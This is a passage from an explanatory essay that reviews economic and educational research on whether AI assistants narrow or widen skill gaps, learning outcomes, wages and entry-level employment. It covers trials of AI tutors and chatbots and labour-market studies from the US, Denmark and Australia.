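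Using the tool well may be a skill of its own, which would make it a third task in the model. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, mostly engineers, study how language models work for three days, with either the free version of ChatGPT or ordinary materials. Gains from ChatGPT didn't depend on grades or prior knowledge, but were larger among students who were good at prompting and checking it. An ordered list of topics to cover raised the average score of beginners with ChatGPT from 0.38 to 0.45 and reduced the spread, though the evidence for the higher average is weak. Twenty students in the comparison group dropped out, against nine with ChatGPT, which makes the groups harder to compare. The paper also describes its measure of skill with AI as self-assessed in one place and inferred from behaviour in another.

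Benzell and Myers warn that their predictions become less clear if people who are good with the tool tend to be bad at the rest of the job. Among these students, though, skill with AI had a positive correlation of 0.46 with scores on the first test. When the two go together, an AI tool that takes skill to use would favour people who are already ahead.

### Jobs change when a tool takes over a task

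The model also holds fixed the time people spend on each task, but in practice, someone who no longer drafts replies has more time for diagnosis. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

Suppose workers originally split their time equally between drafting and diagnosis, so that handing over drafting doubles their time for diagnosis. The stronger worker in the first example then gains from using the drafting tool once its quality passes 1.5, even though the tool still drafts worse than they do. The gap still narrows to a minimum of 1.79, but at half the tool quality, and it exceeds its original size once tool quality passes about 3.7 instead of 7.5. Benzell and Myers likewise expect that letting people reallocate time would generally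 move the turning points without removing them.

Employers can also redesign jobs, and workers can leave them. Freund and Mann (2025) project in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that office workers who are best at processing information will lose, while those who are best at dealing with customers or coordinating will gain. As in the two-task model, who benefits depends on the tasks left to humans, although wages also depend on much else.

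### Are people who are good at one task good at others?

People who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others. Benzell and Myers used 1,618 people's SAT scores from a US survey and found a correlation of 0.61 between the maths and verbal parts of the test, which is used for college admissions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was close to 0.8 in some fields, such as professional and administrative services, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in others, such as legal services. It was not negative in any field. In earlier research, the correlation between cognitive and social skills ranges from about 0.1 to 0.7.

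By contrast, estimates of the correlation between cognitive and manual skills run from about −0.4 to 0.1, and between social and manual skills from −0.6 to −0.4. A tool that helps with the paperwork in a manual trade might therefore help the best tradespeople first, if they are the ones who struggle with paperwork.

The correlation can also change sign inside a firm. Suppose a firm hires only people whose output is 6. It might employ one person with skills of 6 in both drafting and diagnosis, another with 9 in drafting and 4 in diagnosis, and a third with 4 in drafting and 9 in diagnosis. Anyone who is worse at one task has to be better at the other, or the firm wouldn't have hired them. If the firm then buys a drafting tool of quality 9, it opens a gap between these equally productive people. The weakest drafter's output rises to 9, the person with two sixes rises to 7.35, and the best drafter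 stays at 6.

Benzell and Myers derive a formula for the extreme case in which firms sort workers perfectly:

correlation within the firm = −exp(−σ²(1 − r) ÷ 2),

where r is the correlation in the population and σ is the spread of skills, measured in logarithms. With r at 0.61 and σ at 0.5, the correlation within the firm is −0.95. Real firms are nowhere near this. Perfect sorting would leave no weaker and stronger colleagues to compare, and the trials in customer support and consulting found plenty of both. Still, a result from one firm may not hold for the population, and SAT scores are a crude stand-in for the tasks that make up a job.

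### What a trial should measure

Benzell and Myers ask researchers to measure two things that trials usually leave out. The first is each person's skill at each part of the job, tested separately and without the tool. Most trials record only one score for the whole task, which can't show whether the weaker half is worse at every part. The second is the tool's quality at each part, scored on the same scale as the people. Merali's graders did something close to this by marking the models' own answers alongside the participants'. Without those marks, nobody would have known that participants were making good drafts worse.

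The objections above add a third item, a record of which parts people handed over to the AI and how good they thought they were at each. Testing several models at once, as Merali did, would help more than repeating a trial with only the latest model, because it shows whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

With those measurements, a researcher studying the two complaint handlers could predict that the gap would start to grow once the tool's drafting quality rose above 3, and that it would pass its original size at about 7.5. The prediction could be wrong if, for instance, the stronger worker insisted on rewriting the drafts, but the researcher could then find the reason in the record of which tasks each worker handed to the tool.

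## Matthew effects: whether early advantages compound

The fourth premise of the equalizing argument is that gains from an assistant last and compound. How well people do later without the assistant depends a great deal on how they used it. People who let an AI do the work tend to learn less than people who work alone, while those who ask it for explanations learn as much or more. Stronger learners seem somewhat more likely to ask for explanations, so an early lead could grow year after year, but no trial has run long enough to show whether it does.

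### An advantage that feeds on itself

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a famous scientist gets most of the credit when they make the same discovery as an unknown scientist or write a paper with one. That credit brings money and students, which help with the next discovery. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much are given more and those who have little lose what they have.

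In *Matthew Effects in Reading* (1986), the psychologist Keith Stanovich applied the idea to children learning to read. A child who recognizes words easily reads more, which builds vocabulary and makes the next book easier. A child who finds reading hard avoids it and gets less practice, so the gap in their reading ability grows even when they share a classroom.

Under a Matthew effect, today's gap changes how fast each person learns next year, so the gap keeps growing. A complementary skill, by contrast, lets someone gain more from a tool today, which widens a gap once but needn't widen it again.

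Suppose two learners have skills of 100 and 80. The table shows where they end up after ten years at different rates of growth.

| Yearly growth (stronger, weaker) | Stronger | Weaker | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 162.9 | 130.3 | 32.6 | 1.25 |
| 5%, 4% | 162.9 | 118.4 | 44.5 | 1.38 |
| 5%, 7% (a tutor for the weaker learner) | 162.9 | 157.4 | 5.5 | 1.04 |
| 8%, 7% (a tutor for both) | 215.9 | 157.4 | 58.5 | 1.37 |

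A difference of one percentage point in annual growth more than doubles the gap over ten years, from 20 points to 44.5, though about half of that increase would have happened with equal growth. A tutor who raises the weaker learner's growth to 7% nearly closes the gap in ten years, and the two draw level after about twelve. If the tutoring ends after one year and growth returns to 4% for the other nine, the weaker learner reaches only 122. If both learners get a tutor who adds three percentage points to their growth, the gap ends up wider than it would be with no tutor, while the ratio is about the same.

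Different growth rates don't prove a Matthew effect. The stronger learner may have a better school, and would then pull ahead from any starting point. Researchers can test whether the early lead itself causes faster growth by raising the weaker learner's skill once and checking whether that learner then improves faster.

The evidence that early advantages in reading compound is weaker than Stanovich's account suggests. Pfost, Hattie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 25 years of studies that followed children over time and found no general pattern of widening gaps in reading.

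### Sesame Street and other programmes open to everyone

*Sesame Street*, an American television programme that began in 1969, aimed to prepare poor children for school, and any family with a television and a good signal could watch it. The Educational Testing Service evaluated the first seasons and found that the children who watched most learned most, and that this was true of poor children too.

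In *"Sesame Street" Revisited* (1975), Thomas Cook and colleagues re-analysed the data from the programme's evaluation. They noted that the evaluators' staff had visited many of the families and encouraged the children to watch, so the results mixed the effects of the programme and the visits. Children who watched without encouragement learned less. Better-off children were also more likely to watch on their own, so Cook and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably widening the gap it was supposed to close.

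Later evidence points the other way. Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, compared places with good and bad reception of the channels that carried the programme. Where reception was good, children young enough to watch before starting school were later more likely to be in the right grade for their age. The benefit was larger for Black children and in poorer areas. They found no clear effect on adult earnings. Reception was not randomly assigned, but their method avoids the problem of the visits.

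Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis in 1970. It holds that when the media cover a subject more, educated people pick up the information faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. In 1975 they reported that the gap could shrink when an issue worried a whole community. Hwang and Jeong (2009) pooled 35 years of studies and found that educated people knew more, but found little sign that the gap grew over time.

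*The Rhetoric and Reality of Gap Closing* (2005), by the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Paul Papierno, gives the broadest version of the worry. It argues that a programme can close a gap while only disadvantaged children get it, but widen the gap once everyone does, because advantaged children gain more from the same help. The table's last two rows show this pattern. But in the trials of phone tutoring and adaptive software, weak and strong pupils gained about the same amount. In those trials an adult made sure that the weaker pupils took part, much as the visitors did for *Sesame Street*.

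### When the AI does the work

The clearest evidence that an assistant can harm learning comes from maths classes in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils a plain GPT-4 chatbot, others a version that offered teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions, and a comparison group neither. While practising, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group, and pupils with the hints did 127% better.

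The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never used one. The version with hints mostly avoided this harm, but the large advantage it gave pupils during practice didn't carry over to the exam.

Adults doing simple tasks online showed the same pattern within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more problems.

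In the first trial, people who had been given the assistant solved 57% of those last problems, against 74% in the comparison group, and skipped 20% of them, against 11%. This comparison is flawed because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems. The assistant made it easier to pass that cutoff, so weaker people were more likely to remain in the AI group. The second trial fixed this by screening people beforehand, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group still skipped more problems, but that could be due to chance. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%. Nobody in the three trials earned more for correct answers, so people may have put in less effort than they would in a real course.

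Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something useful to their jobs. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 SD, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because those without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

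This trial also shows how assisted performance can become more equal while learning suffers. Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

### AI tutors that raised scores

Other trials found gains on tests taken without AI. The largest such trial in a poor country took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, used a lottery to choose pupils for after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Pupils worked in pairs, starting from a teacher's prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor. Teachers walked around the room to keep them on the subject.

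Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. They gained about 0.23 SD in English on that test and 0.21 SD on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year. But the sessions also gave them up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time.

Pupils at every starting level gained, but those with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more, so the programme widened both gaps. It narrowed the gap between girls and boys, because girls started behind and gained more. Only 52% of eligible pupils had asked to take part, and the lottery results can't tell us how the programme would have affected the rest.

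De Simone and colleagues also cite a trial in Ghana by Henkel and colleagues (2024), in which pupils had a phone for an hour a week and used an AI maths tutor through a messaging app. Their scores rose by 0.36 SD more than those of pupils without it. This average doesn't show which pupils gained most.

In richer countries, AI tutors have mostly matched the alternatives or beaten them:

- In five British secondary schools, 165 pupils got help by chat from human tutors or from a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils helped by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for the others, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, which both have an interest in the result.
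- Pupils revising for British science exams with an AI tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than pupils revising as usual, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports. But 31% of the 929 pupils missed the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, and found equivalent learning gains. "Equivalent" here allows a difference of up to 0.25 SD in either direction, which leaves room for one kind of tutor to be noticeably better.

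All of these tutors were designed for teaching. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.27 SD ahead, though both groups had forgotten some of the material. The AI group was also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

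The weakest students gained the least. Those in the bottom quarter by college grades or admission test scores gained about 0.05 SD, while those in the upper quarters gained between 0.19 and 0.40 SD. These estimates are rough because each quarter had only about 50 students, but the direction is the same as in Nigeria.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments on learning with AI and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Learners tended to benefit where the AI acted as a coach and to be harmed where it could do the practice for them.

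### Two ways of using the same assistant

The contradictory results make more sense when people are grouped by what they asked AI to do. Among Contractor and Reyes's students who used AI, 49% used it mainly to explain things and 32% mainly to write the essay for them. While they had AI, the students who used it mainly to write produced essays 0.54 SD better than the comparison group's. A week later, without AI, that advantage was gone. Their lead on the knowledge test fell from 0.33 to 0.19 SD, while the lead of those who asked for explanations fell from 0.44 to 0.29 SD.

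The programmers divided in a similar way. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations of the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%, at least as high as the average for programmers without AI. These groups were tiny, and the 86% came from just two people.

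In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the people with an assistant used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked by themselves, they solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group.

In all of these studies, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The Turkish trial is the best evidence that how people use AI matters in itself, because it randomized who got hints and who could get solutions.

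Incentives may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers would not be penalized. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers and kept everyone in the lab for at least 50 minutes, so they had little reason to use AI to finish early. Pupils doing homework have much more reason to do so.

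### Who lets the AI do the work

If weaker learners hand more of their work to AI, it would produce a Matthew effect even with equal access, because the people who most need practice would get the least. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They taught 318 students at Chinese universities a short course in Python or game theory, gave two thirds of them a GPT-4o assistant, and examined everyone without it.

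Of the 212 students with the assistant, 113 either ignored it during the assignment or copied its answers with little thought. The others tried the problem first, questioned the answers or corrected mistakes, and did better on the exam. Yi and colleagues sorted students into three levels of prior knowledge, and students were about 16 percentage points more likely to use the assistant actively with each step up.

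Differences in how students used the assistant explain only part of the stronger students' advantage. When Yi and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the link between background and exam scores shrank by 14% to 19% in game theory and by about 31% in Python. Stronger students also gained more from having the assistant in all four comparisons, but any of those gaps could be due to chance.

Other studies disagree about who copies. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for answers had scored about as well on a pretest as people who asked for hints. But the pretest had only three easy problems and may have been too crude to separate the two groups. Anand and Idan found that students' gains depended on their skill with AI, not their grades. Beginners gained more than others only if they were good at using it. Those who weren't learned less, even though they had more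 to learn.

A better assistant could make copying worse. In game theory, 24 of the students in Yi and colleagues' study learned partly by catching the AI's mistakes. In Python, the AI made almost no mistakes, so nobody could learn that way, and more than half of the students copied its answers.

### What a different design can change

Designers have mostly tried to make the assistant withhold the answer, as with the Turkish hints. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for underachieving pupils from poor families that is not allowed to give answers and discusses study strategies instead. Its results suggest that such a mentor can help pupils manage their own learning.

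A tutor that answers with questions works best where pupils can't easily get the answer elsewhere. A school can choose such a tutor for its lessons, but a pupil at home can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that these tutors will solve the problem, and want developers to train general assistants to weigh what users will be able to do later as well as the answer they want now. Companies that compete on helpfulness have little reason to make this change before their competitors do.

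Guidance for the learner may be easier to provide. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a list of topics, which helped those who were worst at using AI the most. Without the list, an extra hour of study a day made no difference to scores, so more time with an assistant doesn't compound by itself.

Time can still matter, because people need some for learning. In *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (2026), Hidalgo-Pérez models workers who split their time between producing with AI and learning. Each year a worker's skill grows with the time spent learning and loses a fixed share of what has built up:

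change in skill = γ × (learning time)^η − Δ × skill,

where γ is how fast practice builds skill, η (below 1) makes each extra hour count for less, and Δ is the share lost. If the shares of time stay fixed, skill settles where the two terms are equal. Hidalgo-Pérez assumes that workers with savings and secure jobs can spend up to 50% of their time learning, and workers without them only 8%. If η were 0.5, the first group would end up with 2.5 times the skill of the second.

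That result doesn't depend on starting skill. In this model, unequal time keeps the two groups apart, so a lead in money lasts but a lead in skill alone doesn't. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing while working with AI, which is too pessimistic. Support agents who had used AI suggestions still worked better during outages, and Contractor and Reyes's students remembered what they had learned.

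### Weeks of evidence about years of learning

The trials are short compared with the time over which a Matthew effect would appear.

| Trial | Time with the AI | Last test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | One week later |
| Yi and colleagues | Up to 80 minutes | Immediately |
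| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions | After the practice |
| Anand and Idan | At least 9 hours over three days | At the end of the three days |
| De Simone and colleagues | Up to 18 hours over six weeks | At the end of the programme |

In the example of two learners who grow by 5% and 4% a year, the gap would widen from 20 points to 20.2 in six weeks. No trial of ordinary size could detect that, though the same growth rates would more than double the gap in ten years. A short trial can therefore miss a Matthew effect, and it can also make a one-off loss look like the start of one. For example, the people who gave up on fractions after fifteen minutes with GPT-5 may have recovered by the next morning.

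Projecting a short-term result into the future is just as risky. De Simone and colleagues found that each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD, and calculated that a full school year would add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD. That assumes pupils learn as much in the hundredth session as in the tenth. In Russia, doubling the time pupils spent on maths software produced no further gains.

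The patent lawyers took a test of unassisted skill after 90 days, the longest interval so far. The experienced lawyers had improved, and the juniors on average had not. An early Matthew effect would look like this, but very few juniors took that test.

A trial that could settle whether early advantages compound would test the same people, working without AI, at least three times over several years. Two tests can show only that a gap changed, but a third would let researchers see whether it was still growing.

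## From performance to pay: wages, jobs and ownership

Even if the gains from an assistant last for years, they raise people's incomes only if someone pays for them. That is the fifth premise, and pay records so far provide little evidence for it. Many Danish workers who use chatbots at work report saving time, but two years after ChatGPT's launch they earned about what they would have earned without them. Pay depends not only on a worker's output but also on how many other people can do the job, whether the employer still fills it, and how much of the revenue goes to the owners of the machines.

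Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, put part of this into one equation:

pay = price of the work × worker's output × labour's share,

where labour's share is what remains of the revenue after the firm has paid for the machines that do some of the tasks. Suppose a translator produces 10 pages a day at $30 a page and keeps all of it, or $300. An assistant raises output to 15 pages. But every translator has the same assistant, so competition pushes the price down to $20 a page, and software takes 10% of the revenue. The translator now earns 15 × $20 × 0.9 = $270, a tenth less than before, for 50% more pages.

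A weaker translator whose output rose from 5 pages to 15 would earn $270 instead of $150, the same as the stronger translator. A trial that measures pages can't show whether the pay of translators as a group rose or fell relative to everyone else's.

### Computers, pencils and broadband

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. The natural interpretation was that computers made workers more productive and employers paid them more for it.

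John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with German data. They found much the same premium for computers, but also sizeable premiums for people who used pencils, calculators or telephones, or who sat down at work. Pencils are not thought to raise wages themselves. People who use them tend to have jobs that already pay well, and the same could be true of people who used computers. Computers may still have affected pay, but Krueger's comparison couldn't measure that effect. Comparing the pay of AI users and non-users today has the same problem.

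Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad (2015) studied a public programme in Norway that had limited funds and so brought broadband to different areas at different times. Whether a firm could get broadband therefore depended partly on the schedule, not only on how keen or well run the firm was. Broadband improved the productivity and job prospects of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. The researchers tentatively suggest that it helped skilled workers with non-routine tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones. The schedule wasn't random, but this is much stronger evidence than Krueger's, and it shows that a tool that reaches a whole workplace can widen the gap between its skilled and unskilled workers.

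Automation explains 50 to 70% of the change in wage inequality between groups of US workers from 1980 to about 2016, according to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, as reported by the robotics news site Robohub. Their examples include self-checkouts, call-centre systems and assembly lines, which mostly took over the tasks of people with less schooling. AI assistants are good at writing and analysis, which better-paid people do more of. Past automation therefore suggests that the effect on pay depends on whose tasks the machine takes over, but it is a poor guide to whether AI will widen or narrow wage gaps.

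### When more people can do the job

Professional pay is high partly because few people can do the work. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that expertise makes a worker productive and also keeps competitors out. Technology can therefore raise or lower an occupation's pay. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall, even if the occupation grows. For example, taxi drivers who use satellite navigation no longer have to memorize a city's streets, so they compete with everyone who can drive.

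The result depends on the assumption that experts can do simple work but other people can't do expert work. Some recent evidence supports it. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it.

In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) applied this idea to AI. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations requires with and without an AI assistant. They used the ratings to estimate how many more workers could qualify for each occupation, and they also estimated how much time AI would save in each. In their model, an occupation's pay rises with time savings and falls as more workers enter.

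The effect of newcomers follows from the formula

pay = B × (number of workers)^(−1/σ),

where B stands for everything else that affects the occupation's pay and σ measures how easily buyers can switch from one occupation's work to another's. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ at 5, a standard value. If the number of paralegals then doubles, their pay falls by about 13%. With σ at 2 it would fall by about 29%, so the estimated power of lower barriers depends a good deal on this number.

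The table shows how pay changes across the economy once workers have moved between occupations. The ratio is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th.

| Scenario | Variance of log pay | 90–10 pay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| AI only lowers entry barriers | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| AI only saves time | 0.253 | 3.88 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

With both effects combined, pay rises by about 21% at the 10th percentile and 32% at the 90th, so low earners gain but fall further behind. The time savings are largest in jobs that demand the most expertise, and people at the very top face little competition from newcomers because hardly anyone is close to qualifying for their jobs, even with AI. Upper-middle earners face more competition, because many people would otherwise fall just short of qualifying for their jobs.

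Hosseini and Lichtinger also model workers who need time to retrain. In this version, AI cuts the average retraining time between occupations from 1.15 years to 0.89, which alone reduces pay inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run. About four fifths of that reduction comes within nine years. Lower barriers therefore reduce inequality slowly, while time savings on the job could affect pay sooner.

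Hosseini and Lichtinger's model assumes that everyone in an occupation earns the same, so it can't capture the narrowing of performance gaps between weak and strong colleagues that most trials found. This assumption contributes more than any other to the rise in inequality in their results. They also warn that a language model's ratings of how AI changes a task are hard to check.

### A model in which AI narrows the wage gap

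Althoff and Reichardt reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, workers have five kinds of skill, choose occupations, and learn on the job when a task demands more skill than they have. They estimated the model with a survey that has followed Americans who were young in 1979. In the model, AI can make people faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it by lowering the skill needed to do it well.

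In their middle scenario for AI progress, the 90–10 pay ratio falls by 24% and average pay rises by 28%. Automation and speed produce most of the rise in average pay but hardly change how pay is distributed. The narrowing comes from simplification, which lets lower-skilled workers compete for jobs that were out of their reach. Relative pay often falls furthest in the occupations that gain the most workers. Althoff told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that the study shows "the more optimistic case" for AI and labour market inequality.

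This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI simplifies tasks for weaker workers. Althoff and Reichardt take this from trials such as those with consultants, writers and support agents, so their model extends the trials' finding to wages but can't confirm the finding itself. If more jobs resemble running a small business in Kenya, where weaker owners did worse with an AI adviser, the effect could shrink or reverse. The model's equations also allow for AI making a task more demanding.

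The second is that firms compete perfectly for workers, so each person earns exactly what they add to revenue. An employer with little competition for staff could keep paying a junior's wage to a junior who produces as much as a senior.

The model also raises a concern about the fourth premise. When tasks get easier, people have less reason to build skills and fewer demanding tasks to learn from, so average skill falls and holds back growth. Verbal skills lose the most value. Among university subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value, while engineering, mechanics and architecture gain it.

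Althoff and Reichardt first assume that everybody uses AI. When they add the cost of adopting it, which current data suggest is highest for lower-skilled workers, use becomes uneven. The pay ratio still falls by 15%, but the gain in average pay shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Because average pay barely rises, the narrower gap has to come partly from lower pay for some workers.

The two models disagree less than they seem to, since both find that easier entry compresses pay. Althoff and Reichardt assume that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones in the same job, while Hosseini and Lichtinger leave this effect out. The models also differ on how much large productivity gains in expert jobs raise pay there. The trials support Althoff and Reichardt on well-defined tasks, but neither model has much support yet from data on earnings.

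### What Danish workers earned

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, come closest to testing the fifth premise directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including customer support, law, teaching and software. They matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared how the pay of chatbot users and non-users had changed since before ChatGPT. This avoids the pencil problem because any fixed difference between the groups predates the chatbots and cancels out.

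Chatbots had about zero effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for people who reported large productivity gains, and in occupations where employers set pay flexibly.

Low use doesn't explain this. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks at work, so employers presumably got more work for the same salary. Most of these workers negotiate their pay every year, so they had already had one or two chances to ask for a share of the gains.

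Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most often into IT support or office work, which require no formal credential. Those who moved tended to go to better-paid jobs, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. This is the pattern we should see early on if assistants lower entry barriers, and it suggests that they may raise pay more by helping people change jobs than by making them better at the jobs they have. However, people who change jobs may be unusually ambitious, which could also explain their gains, and there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

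The Danish study is good evidence that early gains in output didn't reach pay quickly. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because its records end in December 2024, assistants have improved a great deal since, and pay can take years to respond to a new technology.

### The post that is never opened

As Lichtinger points out, trials can't record a firm's decision not to hire. A tool can lead to that decision and still narrow the gap among the firm's current employees.

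Suppose a law firm needs 100 routine memos a month and employs ten juniors who write 10 each. AI then writes 30 of the memos by itself, leaving enough work for seven juniors. It also helps each junior write 14 memos a month, so the remaining 70 need only five people. If the juniors take over some of the seniors' work, the firm may keep a sixth. In a trial, these juniors would produce 40% more, and the gap between their work and the seniors' would shrink, but four of the ten jobs would be gone unless cheaper memos led clients to order many more.

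Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for this pattern in the online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 3.7% of firms that had done so accounted for about 16% of employment. Before 2023, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms, while senior employment did not diverge in this way.

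The adopters hired fewer juniors but didn't fire more, and tasks that AI can do disappeared from their advertisements for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of juniors taking over senior work, the only change that brings jobs back in the law firm example. Graduates of mid-tier universities lost more ground than graduates of the most or least prestigious ones.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when the tools could replace fairly little work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, though they can't confirm this with their data. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, the jobs could come back. Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways the comparison didn't account for, though an additional test found no sign that interest rates explain the result.

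*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

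Like the résumé study, this one found that firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they mostly use it as a helper.

There are reasons to be cautious about blaming AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The pattern weakens when they adjust for the education that occupations require, which could mean either that something else is hurting graduates or that AI hurts graduates in particular. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the decline is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Other researchers blame remote work, which is common in exposed occupations and may favour established staff, although the pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and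 Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful. In two sets of US government data, the youngest workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by roughly 16% and 12% relative to comparison groups, but the second figure became much smaller and less certain under a different method. Young workers had lost similar ground during and after earlier recessions, when there were no AI chatbots. Meng and Chen conclude that these jobs have probably become harder for young people to get, but that the data are not enough to attribute this to AI.

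### Denmark and Australia

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in AI-exposed Danish occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had cut young workers' jobs no more than other workplaces. If AI were directly causing the fall, it should appear first in the firms that use AI.

The Danish result conflicts with the US résumé study, and this may be partly because the two define adopters differently. An American firm that hires somebody to build AI into its operations is probably planning to change how it works. By late 2024 most Danish employers in exposed occupations had taken some step to promote chatbots, but that might mean only telling staff to use them. The Danish result is good evidence that giving staff a chatbot doesn't reduce hiring, but weaker evidence about firms that reorganize around AI.

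The signs are weaker still in Australia. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the government's employment department (DEWR), finds that employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. In the department's statistical model, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. But the link was not statistically significant when the department used either of two other measures of exposure, or when it left the pandemic years out of the earlier trend. Many of the exposed jobs are clerical jobs that were already shrinking before ChatGPT.

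Employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older people, and more young graduates worked in degree-level jobs. This is reassuring about young people as a whole, but it doesn't contradict the US finding, which concerns young people in exposed occupations. A separate study of linked Australian records, which DEWR cites, found some signs of lower hiring in that group. The department didn't examine wages.

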